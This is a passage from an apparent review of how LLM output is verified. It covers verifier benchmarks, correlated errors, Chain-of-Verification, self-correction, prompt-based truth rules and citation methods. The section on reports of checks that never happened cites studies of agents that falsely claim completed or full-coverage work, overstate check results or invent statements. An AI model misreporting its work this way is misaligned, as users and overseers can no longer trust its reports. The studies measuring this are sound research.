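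3. If the confidence is below 0.6, the system changes the label to "not enough information".

The third step is a form of abstention. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, DAVinCI raised the best classifier's accuracy from 0.42 to 0.48. Always giving the most common label would score 0.36. On CLIMATE-FEVER, which covers climate change, the best result was 0.66, but always answering "not enough information" would score about 0.65. Both datasets came with the correct evidence attached, so DAVinCI didn't have to search for it. DAVinCI describes the pipeline clearly, but it isn't an accurate verifier. Its design also includes tracing a claim to parts of the model that wrote it, but the current version doesn't do this.

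One of DAVinCI's classifiers scored 0.48 on FEVER with the full passage but only 0.30 with a short extract. A short passage is useful only if it is the right one. A small model chose DAVinCI's extracts, whereas people chose the passages in Niwa and colleagues' study, which may explain their seemingly opposite result.

### How accurate are the best verifiers?

The usual test for the judging step is LLM-AggreFact, which pairs 29,320 claims with documents and human verdicts. It scores a verifier by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%.

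*ThinknCheck* (2026) reports a score of 75.3 for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and 78.1 for its own verifier, which has only about a billion parameters. In *GauntletScore* (November 2026), Hobbs and Hinson reported 79.5 for their company's system, which combines three models. That is level with Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, the best single model on the public leaderboard, but only about four points above GPT-4, which is surprisingly little progress.

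Part of the explanation is that the benchmark labels are unreliable. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 that make up LLM-AggreFact, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" both mean Manchester United. After they fixed the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro-F1 rose from 76 to 86 out of 100. The rise is somewhat inflated because they only inspected examples where at least one model had disagreed with the label, so errors that the models shared with the human labellers stayed in.

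The choice of test affects the score even more. GPT-4o scores 75.9 on LLM-AggreFact but 90.0 on the benchmark in *InFi-Check* (2026). GauntletScore gets 91 on one of LLM-AggreFact's datasets and 60 on another. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use in predicting how well a verifier will check a clinic report until somebody has tried the verifier on similar documents.

### What an imperfect verifier lets through

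Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many flags are wrong or how many errors remain, which a user would notice. Suppose a text has 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a verifier catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average, it flags 12.5 claims, of which 8 are false and 4.5 are true, so about a third of its flags are mistakes. It misses 2 false claims, so about 2.3% of the unflagged claims are false, compared with 10% of all the claims in the text.

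That is a large improvement, but a long report is still likely to contain an error the verifier missed. Each claim has a 10% chance of being false, and a false claim has a 20% chance of passing, so 2% of all claims are undetected errors. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a report of 200 claims is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. To bring that down to 5%, the verifier would have to catch 99.7% of false claims.

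These figures also apply only if every false claim reaches the verifier. Claimify captured 87.6% of checkable details. If an extractor with that coverage misses false details as often as true ones, a verifier that catches 80% of the false claims it receives would catch 70% of all false claims. With VeriScore as the extractor, it would catch 45%.

Measured rates give worse results than the worked example. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial verifiers that each kept about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on the narrower task of spotting false bibliographic entries without looking anything up. The table applies these rates to 100 items, 10 of them false.

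| Verifier | False items caught | True items wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right | False items that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 8.0 | 4.5 | 64% | 2.0 |
| Hobbs and Hinson's commercial verifiers | 6.7 | 9.9 | 40% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on citations | 9.1 | 13.9 | 40% | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 on citations | 9.1 | 63.2 | 13% | 0.9 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 catch the same number of false citations, but a user relying on DeepSeek would have to recheck most of the bibliography. When false claims are rarer, a larger share of any verifier's flags are wrong. If only one claim in 100 is false, the verifier in the worked example flags, on average, 0.8 false claims and about 5 true ones per 100 claims checked, so 86% of its flags are wrong.

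### When the writer and the verifier make the same mistakes

A verifier's catch rate is measured on a test set, but the errors in a real draft were written by a model, which might rate them as plausible. If the verifier also rates them as plausible, it will miss more of them. Suppose a draft contains ten false claims and the verifier caught 80% of the errors in its test set. At that rate, two false claims would pass. But if the verifier shares half of the writing model's mistakes and catches only 20% of those, while still catching 80% of the rest, five would pass.

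Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even those from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, weaker models scored higher than they should have, because errors they shared with the grading model were marked correct.

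A user might add a second verifier to catch what the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two verifiers that each miss 20% would together miss 4% if their errors were independent. With the correlation of 0.25 found for written verdicts in the study, they would miss 8%. If they always failed on the same claims, they would miss 20%, and the second would catch nothing extra. So a second verifier still helps, but only about three quarters as much as it would if their errors were independent. If a flag from either verifier is enough, the second one's false alarms could also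 raise the share of true claims flagged from 5% to nearly 10%.

Using another company's model as the second verifier may do little to reduce how often both verifiers accept a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors but hardly changed this rate. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the rate was 9.8% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs across families. With another method, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. Each model's own accuracy mattered more to the rate than its family did.

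They also describe a test that needs no answer key. It asks each model about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is more than 72. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. The test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It missed the rest because a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is still consistent.

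Shared causes also lower the 98% figure. If the 200 claims fell into 50 groups of four that were true or false together, and the verifier passed or caught each group as a whole, the chance of at least one error getting through would drop to about 64%. But the errors that got through would come in groups of four, much as the clinic's wrong patient count also made the €150 figure and the conclusion wrong.

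### When a wrong flag changes a true claim

A wrong flag wastes the time someone spends looking at it. If the system also rewrites whatever it flags, it can turn a true claim into a false one, for example by changing the clinic's correct figure of 5,000 patients to the 4,500 in the old leaflet.

In the worst case, this happens to every wrongly flagged claim. In the example of 100 claims, the system then repairs the 8 false claims it caught, misses 2 and spoils 4.5 correct ones. If every repair succeeds, the text ends with 6.5 errors instead of 10. But repairs often fail. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to correct factual errors in English texts and counted only errors that the model had already located. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 86% of them and GPT-5.4 fixed 64%. At GPT-5.4's rate, the text would end with about 9.4 errors, only slightly fewer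 than the original 10.

The result also depends on the draft's error rate. Below about 6%, automatic rewriting with this verifier would spoil true claims more often than it fixed false ones, even if it repaired every error the verifier caught. Real systems should do better than this worst case, since a model that looks at the evidence again will leave some wrongly flagged claims alone. Still, marking a claim as doubtful is safer than rewriting it, particularly late in a project when few errors remain. A system that does rewrite should keep the old wording so that a person can restore it.

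### Can models find errors in an agent's work?

The verifiers described so far judge one claim against some evidence. Qiu and colleagues' November 2026 study also tested a task closer to long collaboration, which was finding errors in agent conversations. An agent is a model that works through a job over many turns by planning and calling tools, such as a database or a search engine. The researchers took records of real agent conversations, planted an error in one turn, and rewrote the later turns to fit it. In one case, a database returned an author's ID as 5, and the altered turn reported it as 8. The researchers then asked 14 models whether the conversation contained an error and where it began.

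Half of the conversations were clean, so guessing would score about 50%. In English, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 72%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same. In Chinese, Gemini scored 65% and the other 13 models scored between 46% and 55%, which is no better than guessing. The models almost never answered "uncertain", although that answer earned half a point.

Among the faulty conversations it flagged, Gemini correctly named the turn where the error began in 76% of the English ones and 55% of the Chinese ones. A model that flagged 70% of faulty conversations and traced 76% of those correctly would find the origin of the error in 53% of all faulty conversations. The study did not test whether models could repair an agent conversation. The correction rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini come from short factual texts, where errors are also easier to detect. Gemini's detection score on the English texts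 was 85%.

Some of the gap may come from the test itself. In samples the researchers checked by hand, only 92% of the planted agent errors in English and 84% of those in Chinese were valid. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, though the researchers report that models that did well on planted errors also tended to do well on natural ones. The 14 models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have appeared since. Some difficulty probably remains, because the verifier has to compare each turn with everything before it, and general knowledge can't tell it whether the database returned 5 or 8.

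### Should language models verify language models?

Yin objects that a second language model makes errors in the same way as the first. Critics argue more broadly that a model asked to check an answer can misread the source, accept a citation that does not exist, or find support that is not there, leaving the user with a second opinion that looks like verification. They add that many checks need no judgment, since a program can look up a citation's identifier or search a document for a quotation.

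The usual reply is that the objection applies more to an open request, such as "check this report", than to a narrow question with the passage attached. A model can answer "Does this page of the register support the claim that the clinic has 5,000 patients?" by reading the page instead of relying on memory. Niwa and colleagues' results support this: supplying the deciding passage raised GPT-5.1's score from 0.549 to 0.770 and Sonnet 5's from 0.600 to 0.753. The results also suggest leaving out the rest of the draft. When one of the small open models saw the full answer around a claim, the share of claims it called "supported" rose from 54% to 93%, even though it was told to judge only the claim. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

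Agreement between models also means more when both have the document. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the two commercial verifiers confidently agreed that the document supported the claim in about a fifth of cases, and they were right in 98.7% of those. But the models' errors are not necessarily independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two quite different kinds of model as graders of written work and found that one kind made nearly all the same confident errors as the other. A panel also does not necessarily outperform its best member. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore's three models together scored 80.0 and the strictest of them scored 79.6 alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

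The reply is convincing for the judging step, but it assumes that somebody has already split the text properly and found the right passage. In most automatic systems, language models also do much of that work. A verifier that reads the wrong page of the register still answers a narrow question confidently, so the record of a check should include the passage it read. A person can compare that passage with the claim in a few seconds.

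## Can a model check itself without outside evidence?

Asking a model to check its own answer requires no documents and only some extra text, so it is often the first safeguard people try. It can work only if the model learned something in training that it didn't use in its draft. Self-checking therefore can't verify the clinic's patient count, which the model never learned, but it may catch a politician placed on the wrong list if the model learned where that politician was born.

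### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known method of this kind is Chain-of-Verification, or CoVe. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps, all carried out by the same model:

1. Draft. The model answers as usual. Asked for politicians born in New York City, it lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
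2. Plan. It reads the request and the draft, then writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. Answer. It answers each question. Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. Revise. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a new list without Clinton and Bloomberg.

The versions of CoVe differ mainly in what the model's input contains during step 3. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, from a prompt that includes the draft. The two-step version moves all the questions to a new prompt without the draft. The factored version also leaves out the draft, but gives each question its own prompt so that the answers cannot influence each other. A fourth version, factor+revise, adds a separate call for each question to compare its answer with the draft and mark any conflict before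 the final rewrite.

Hiding the draft matters because a model predicts each word from everything in its input. If the draft lists Clinton among people born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born, and the check may repeat the error.

The researchers tested CoVe on Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023. The list columns below give the share of listed names that were right. The last column gives FActScore, the share of facts that were supported.

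| Version | Lists of people by profession and birthplace | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factor+revise | – | – | 71.4% |

Every version that hid the draft beat the joint one. In the biographies, however, the explicit comparison added more (7.7 points) than hiding the draft did (2.9 points). Part of the gain came from writing less. The average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3, losing roughly half a supported fact and nearly four unsupported ones. The lists lost a larger share of their correct content, since the two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones.

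Only about 17% of the names in the first lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. As a rough calculation, suppose a list has 17 correct names and 83 wrong ones, and each check reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. The model would keep about 12 correct names and 25 wrong ones, so 32% of the new list would be correct, the same as the factored version's score. The check would nearly double the share of correct names, but about two thirds of the remaining names would still be wrong.

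The factored version also did better on the Wikipedia categories with open questions (22%) than with yes/no questions (19%). Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim phrased as a yes/no question, whether or not the claim was true. "Where was Clinton born?" is therefore a better check than "Was Clinton born in New York?"

### Later versions of the method

CoVe was weakest on very rare facts, where a search-based system from the same period still did better. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) adds retrieval to CoVe for engineering work. The system, CoVe-RAG+, fetches documents before drafting, then answers each verification question from those documents and gives the answer a confidence score. If the score is too low, it fetches more documents and tries again.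 It flags any claims it still cannot verify so the user can see them.

Joseph's design is sensible, but its main result is hard to use. Joseph reports FActScores of 55.9 for CoVe, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the combination, and describes the gain as 28%. Dhuliawala and colleagues reported the same three scores in 2023 for Llama 65B's biographies with no check, with joint CoVe and with factor+revise, and also called the gain 28%. Two different experiments on different tasks are very unlikely to produce the same three scores, so Joseph's can't count as independent evidence that adding retrieval works. Joseph also had five mechanical engineers rate 100 answers, and the average rating for factual accuracy rose from 3.8 to 4.6 out of 5.

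Checking with CoVe doesn't necessarily make a model's writing more timid. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied CoVe to open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on programming problems and short stories. For the programs, they measured the share of techniques in a solution that were absent from a set of human solutions. CoVe raised this share in most models, by about 2% to 4% in two mid-sized ones and by up to 12.5% in the smallest. The stories also became more varied, and the models' ability to solve the problem within the rules hardly changed. The study measured creativity, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the new material was true. In a factual report, anything new added during revision needs its own check.

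Having a model ask itself more questions doesn't reliably improve its checking either, since a wrong answer to one of them can mislead it. *When to Rethink* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, found this by comparing prompts that had the model write and answer one, two or three questions before judging its own answer. Rewording the checking prompt alone also clearly affected performance.

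### Why reviewing an argument is harder

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) appeared at about the same time as the CoVe paper and reported a much less encouraging result. In the procedure it calls intrinsic self-correction, the model answers a question, reviews its whole answer for problems, and answers again without any outside feedback.

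One school maths problem asks what gift bags will cost for a party. Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent quarter to get 12 guests, then multiplied by 0.75 again and answered 9 bags and $18. After reviewing its work, it gave the right answer of 12 bags and $24. But across the set of problems this one came from, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

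| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, school maths | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

All but the GPT-3.5 scores come from samples of 200 questions, so some of the smaller drops could be chance. Llama 2's could not.

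Huang and colleagues also explain why earlier papers had found gains. Some had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Another paper had given the model clearer instructions in the review than in the original request. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, and pointing out the missing words had raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 at the start to include all the words, coverage reached 81.8%, and the review then lowered it to 75.1%.

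Debate among several copies of a model does not make up for a lack of outside evidence. On school maths, three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after two rounds of debate, whereas a majority vote over as many answers as the debate produced scored 88.2%.

### When both results hold

CoVe breaks a list into independent facts. The model can answer a short question about Clinton's birthplace without seeing the list, and the answer appears many times in the training text. A step in a calculation has no such separate record. To check the $18, the model has to solve the problem again, and it may repeat the mistake of subtracting the absent guests twice. Huang's procedure also leaves the first answer in view, as the weakest version of CoVe does.

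The share of first answers that are right matters as well. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy after a revision as

Δ = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

Revision improves accuracy only when *A*, the share of first answers that are right, is below *R* ÷ (*R* + *H*), where *R* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and *H* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, *R* was 35.0% and *H* was 5.4%, so the break-even point was about 87%. The model started at 89%, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points after revision. If it had started at 80% with the same *R* and *H*, it would have gained 2.7 points.

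Only 17% of the items in CoVe's initial lists were correct, so even a crude check had many errors to fix. GPT-4 already solved nearly all the school maths problems, so checking could add little to its score, and each correct answer it changed to a wrong one lowered that score.

A long collaboration contains both kinds of claim. CoVe could catch a wrong founding date for a well-known charity in the clinic report, but a model reviewing the clinic's €150 figure would only repeat the division and confirm the result.

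### Have reasoning models changed this?

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer and can correct their own errors along the way, which leaves fewer errors to find in a second pass.

Zhang's September 2026 study covers 29 open models, some of them reasoning models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.5 points on school maths. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct ones to wrong, although about half of its first attempts hit the length limit before it finished reasoning.

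Zhang tested five revision prompts on 11 models with BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, while prompts that pushed the model to switch its answer introduced more errors than they corrected. Users who write "are you sure? I think that's wrong" are probably using one of the worse prompts.

A system can also revise only some answers. In an exploratory test, Zhang trained a small classifier to decide whether an answer was worth revising, based on signals such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% with the classifier. On other tasks, the classifier blocked useful revisions. One Qwen model's score on the cause-and-effect questions rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% with the classifier.

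*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results. Across five models from companies including Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, self-correction helped most on SAT problems, which require finding true and false values that satisfy a long logical formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by substituting the values. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average and made a right answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

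Results were much less stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a wrong answer to a right one on 10.6% of the questions and a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%. Its accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, which could be chance. On another benchmark, gains tended to be larger on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

How easily an answer can be verified therefore seems a better guide to whether a model can check it than whether the answer involves facts or reasoning. A model can usefully check a report against explicit requirements, such as that every section gives a cost or that the percentages add up to 100. Neither study tested long documents or the strongest models of late 2026, and both prompted already trained models instead of training them to verify their work.

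### Truth rules that users write

Many users look for the same protection in written rules that they paste into a chat or save as standing instructions. One set, called the "Reality Filter", requires a chatbot to put "[Inference]", "[Speculation]" or "[Unverified]" before unsupported statements, and to write "I cannot verify this" when it has no way to check. If any part of a reply is unverified, the whole reply needs a label. If the chatbot breaks a rule, it must announce a correction.

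In *Fact Check*, Ya shared the "Truth Protocol" in 2025 as a command for the browser assistant HARPA AI. It requires a citation for every claim that isn't obvious, a confidence rating with a reason, and a date on anything that may change. The model must also verify that its links work and support the claims, then run a final self-check and revise until it complies.

CRAFT is a working environment for Claude that applies its rules during long sessions. Ketelsen's *How to catch AI hallucinations before they reach production* describes four checks that CRAFT applies to a claim: whether the model can trace it to a particular file, whether the model read the data in this session or recalled it, whether the claim conflicts with a recorded lesson from earlier work, and whether it has been tested or is an assumption. CRAFT also scores each claim from 0 to 100. Claims based on evidence read directly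 from a file score at least 80, and those based on pure reasoning score less than 30. The score drops by 10 points once the session has used 70% of its token allowance.

| Rule | What the prompt can change | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Label unverified claims | The wording of the reply | A way to tell which claims need the label |
| Admit ignorance | How often the model abstains | The missing fact |
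| Check that links work and support the claim | Whether the model tries, if it can open web pages | Web access, or the text of the source |
| Give a confidence score | Whether a score appears | Proof that claims scored 80 are right more often than claims scored 50 |
| Trace claims to a file | Where the model looks first | The file itself |
| Announce corrections | The form of the admission | Whatever detects the error |

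Under all these rules, the model judges its own claims, so the labels are only as reliable as its judgment. If the model treats the 4,000 patients as established because the user said so, the figure gets no label, and a reader who sees labels elsewhere may take it as verified. CRAFT's first two questions are the most useful because they concern files that exist and events a program can record. A log of opened files is better evidence than the model's own account for answering "was this read in this session?"

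Ketelsen reports that CRAFT caught nine files that wrongly described it as open source. This is the maker's own account and has no comparison group, but it shows that such a routine needs a source to check claims against, which in this case was the licence text.

### What prompts achieved in controlled tests

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 clinical cases, each containing one detail the researchers had invented, such as a laboratory test or a disease that doesn't exist. On average, the models repeated the invented detail or built on it 66% of the time. A short cautionary instruction lowered the average to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the randomness of text generation to zero did not help.

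That is a large effect for one line of text, though GPT-4o still accepted almost a quarter of the inventions. The task also suits a warning unusually well. An invented disease has no record in the training text, so a cautious model has some basis for questioning it. The same warning would probably help the clinic much less, because nothing about "4,000 patients" looks odd.

Newer models aren't necessarily safer on this test. The software vendor Respan describes a 2026 follow-up in *npj Digital Medicine* in which GPT-5, without the warning, accepted 65% of the inventions, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

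Instructions to abstain can work almost perfectly when the model only has to detect that it has no evidence. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such an instruction eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both models from 2024. A second test in the paper removes the context from 100 questions and counts only abstention as correct. A program that always abstained would get a perfect score, so this test measures whether a model follows the instruction, not whether it can tell when to abstain.

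*I-CALM* (2026) makes the instruction more precise by specifying how answers are scored. The prompt includes a request for the model's confidence, the rewards for answering and abstaining, and norms of truthfulness and humility. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Changing the rewards in the prompt can move this threshold without changing the model, but the choice still depends on the model's estimate of its chance of being right.

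Abstaining more often can reduce errors, but it also leaves more questions unanswered. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared models on questions about people, places and other entities. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated on 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. OpenAI's SimpleQA results showed the same pattern. However, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini declined about half of all the questions, and a user who gets "I cannot verify this" that often may switch the rule off.

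### Do the rules last through a long conversation?

A truth rule pasted in at turn 1 usually stays in the history, but its influence can shrink as other text accumulates around it.

How much a model's accuracy falls over a long conversation depends on how the user gives instructions. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models keep following users' instructions for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by up to 12% between the first and last turns when the model had one instruction, received all its instructions at once, or had them replaced at regular intervals. When the user added or replaced instructions at arbitrary points, as people do in real work, accuracy fell by an average of 27%.

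A small model can keep following a very simple rule fairly well. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to answer only in French while the user wrote in English. After eight turns, the model had answered entirely in French in 78% of the 32 conversations. Increasing its attention to the instruction raised this to as much as 91%. That fits the idea that the rule had lost influence, but with so few conversations the difference could be chance.

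Storing standing instructions separately appears to help much more. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that keeps them apart from the rest of the history, which it compresses and searches by topic. When the researchers removed the separate store, the score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. A search by topic would rarely return "label unverified claims", because that rule isn't about any topic.

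Repeating the rule is the easier alternative, and *DIAL* (2026) shows why it may be necessary. The paper describes a model trained to adjust its replies according to a control line. When the line was given only in the first turn, its effect began to weaken at turn 2, and the score was 0.12 by turn 10. A version that applied the adjustment inside the model at every turn scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

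None of these experiments used a truth rule, and lapses in a truth rule may be harder to notice than lapses in an instruction to write in French. A user notices at once when a reply arrives in English, but when a model stops adding "[Unverified]" labels, its text looks more certain.

### Reports of checks that never happened

A model told to "verify every link before you answer" can also falsely claim that it did. Phan (2026) points out in *The Verification Theatre* that labs advertise models that check their own work, and cites a test by the evaluator Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished 29% of a set of impossible coding tasks, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

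Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming on work that the models could have done. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to vet mathematical proofs or look for security flaws, and to describe the scope of their review. All the files fitted into each model's context. A program checked the log of each run to see which files the model or its helper agents had opened. The standard was lenient, since seeing a single line unique to a file was enough for that file to count.

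The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the final reports by comparing them with the program's list of opened and unopened files.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs that admitted the gap | Incomplete runs that left it out | Incomplete runs that claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
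| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Gemini's row covers only 40 runs because it refused three of the five tasks. Grok's reports rarely contained an outright false claim, but leaving gaps unmentioned would mislead a reader just as much. Reports from 152 runs mentioned a gap. Of the other 988 runs, only 366 (37%) had touched every file, so a report that mentions no gap is weak evidence that the run was complete.

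Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched everything. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than the ones in the table, so current rates may differ.

Agents also overstate the results of checks they did perform. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found false claims of completed or verified work in all five models it tested, from 17 for an Opus model to 55 for a Sonnet model. About half of Sonnet's were overstatements with no underlying defect, such as a claim that all checks had passed when its own numbers were below the required level. The other models' false claims mostly hid real defects, such as a missing output. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes between research agents inventing a number and taking a real one from the wrong experiment. A search of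 the logs would expose an invented number but might miss one from the wrong experiment, because that number does appear in the logs.

Sometimes an agent's errors come partly from its tools. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a user who wanted to know how many documents from 1920 existed, and an archive search that returned "Found 20 document(s)". Agents made far fewer excessive claims when the tool's reply also disclosed its limits. Models that checked the agents' answers against the original reply were also misled, and mostly reversed their verdicts after seeing the fuller one.

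The user can challenge the model, but an admission of error proves little by itself, because models also give way to users who are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 mixed accurate tables with three invented statements about a research project, all in the same confident tone. The model admitted the inventions only after the user had noticed inconsistencies and gone to the source documents, which provided the reliable evidence of the error.

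*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that any claim of completed work state the version it covers, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains unverified. Rules like the Truth Protocol could require the same four items. The model can write most of them, but a program should use the log to fill in the list of files read.

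## Does requiring sources keep answers factual?

Requiring a source for every claim gives the user something to check besides the model's own statement. But a model without access to documents can only cite from memory, and it can get a citation wrong as easily as any other fact. Even with access, the accuracy of an answer depends heavily on whether the model reads the source before or after it writes the claim.

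### Three ways to attach a source

The usual method is to retrieve documents before writing the answer. If a user asks how many patients the clinic has, the system fetches the clinic's leaflet, adds its text to the model's input, and tells the model to answer from it and cite it. This guarantees that the leaflet exists and was available to the model, but the reply may still contradict it. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models frequently add unsupported statements or contradict the documents, even when the documents are relevant.

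In the second method, the model writes a claim, such as "The clinic has 4,500 patients", and the system then searches for a document that supports it. Every claim that keeps its citation has therefore passed some comparison with a document. But because the search looks for agreement, any page that repeats a false figure will count as support. Finding the right document is also hard. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions CiteME, a 2024 test in which language models identified the right paper to cite only 4% to 18% of the time. CiteGuard, a 2025 system that retrieves papers and checks them, reached 68% on the same test.

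In the third method, the model copies a passage from the source before writing a claim based on it. A program can then confirm, without any judgment, that the quoted words appear in the document. Anthropic offers developers a feature that returns the exact position of the supporting passage in the source. Matching the words does not establish whether the claim follows from the quotation or whether the quotation omits something important. If the leaflet reads "The clinic had 4,500 patients when it moved in 2019", a model could accurately quote the first five words and write that the clinic has 4,500 patients today.

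Saxena and colleagues (2025), also cited by Onweller and colleagues, compared adding citations during writing with adding them afterwards. They found a consistent trade-off between how many claims get a citation and how many of the citations are correct. A system can combine the two methods by retrieving documents, quoting from them, writing the claim, and then checking the claim against the full passage.

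### How HalluHard tests citations

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, tests models that must cite sources over several turns. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from a 2025 study of AI tools for legal research by Magesh, Surani and colleagues. Half of the research questions concern papers with more than 1,000 citations and half concern papers with 5 to 30.

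Each conversation has three turns. The tested model answers the opening question, and a second model plays the user, reading the conversation so far before asking each of two follow-up questions. At every turn, the tested model receives the full history and an instruction to put a citation beside each factual claim. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation domains and sampled five claims per reply, for up to 1,500 claims per domain. Sampling a fixed number stops a model from improving its score by writing very little.

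An automatic judge then checks each claim:

1. It searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds of five results each, and stops when it has enough evidence.
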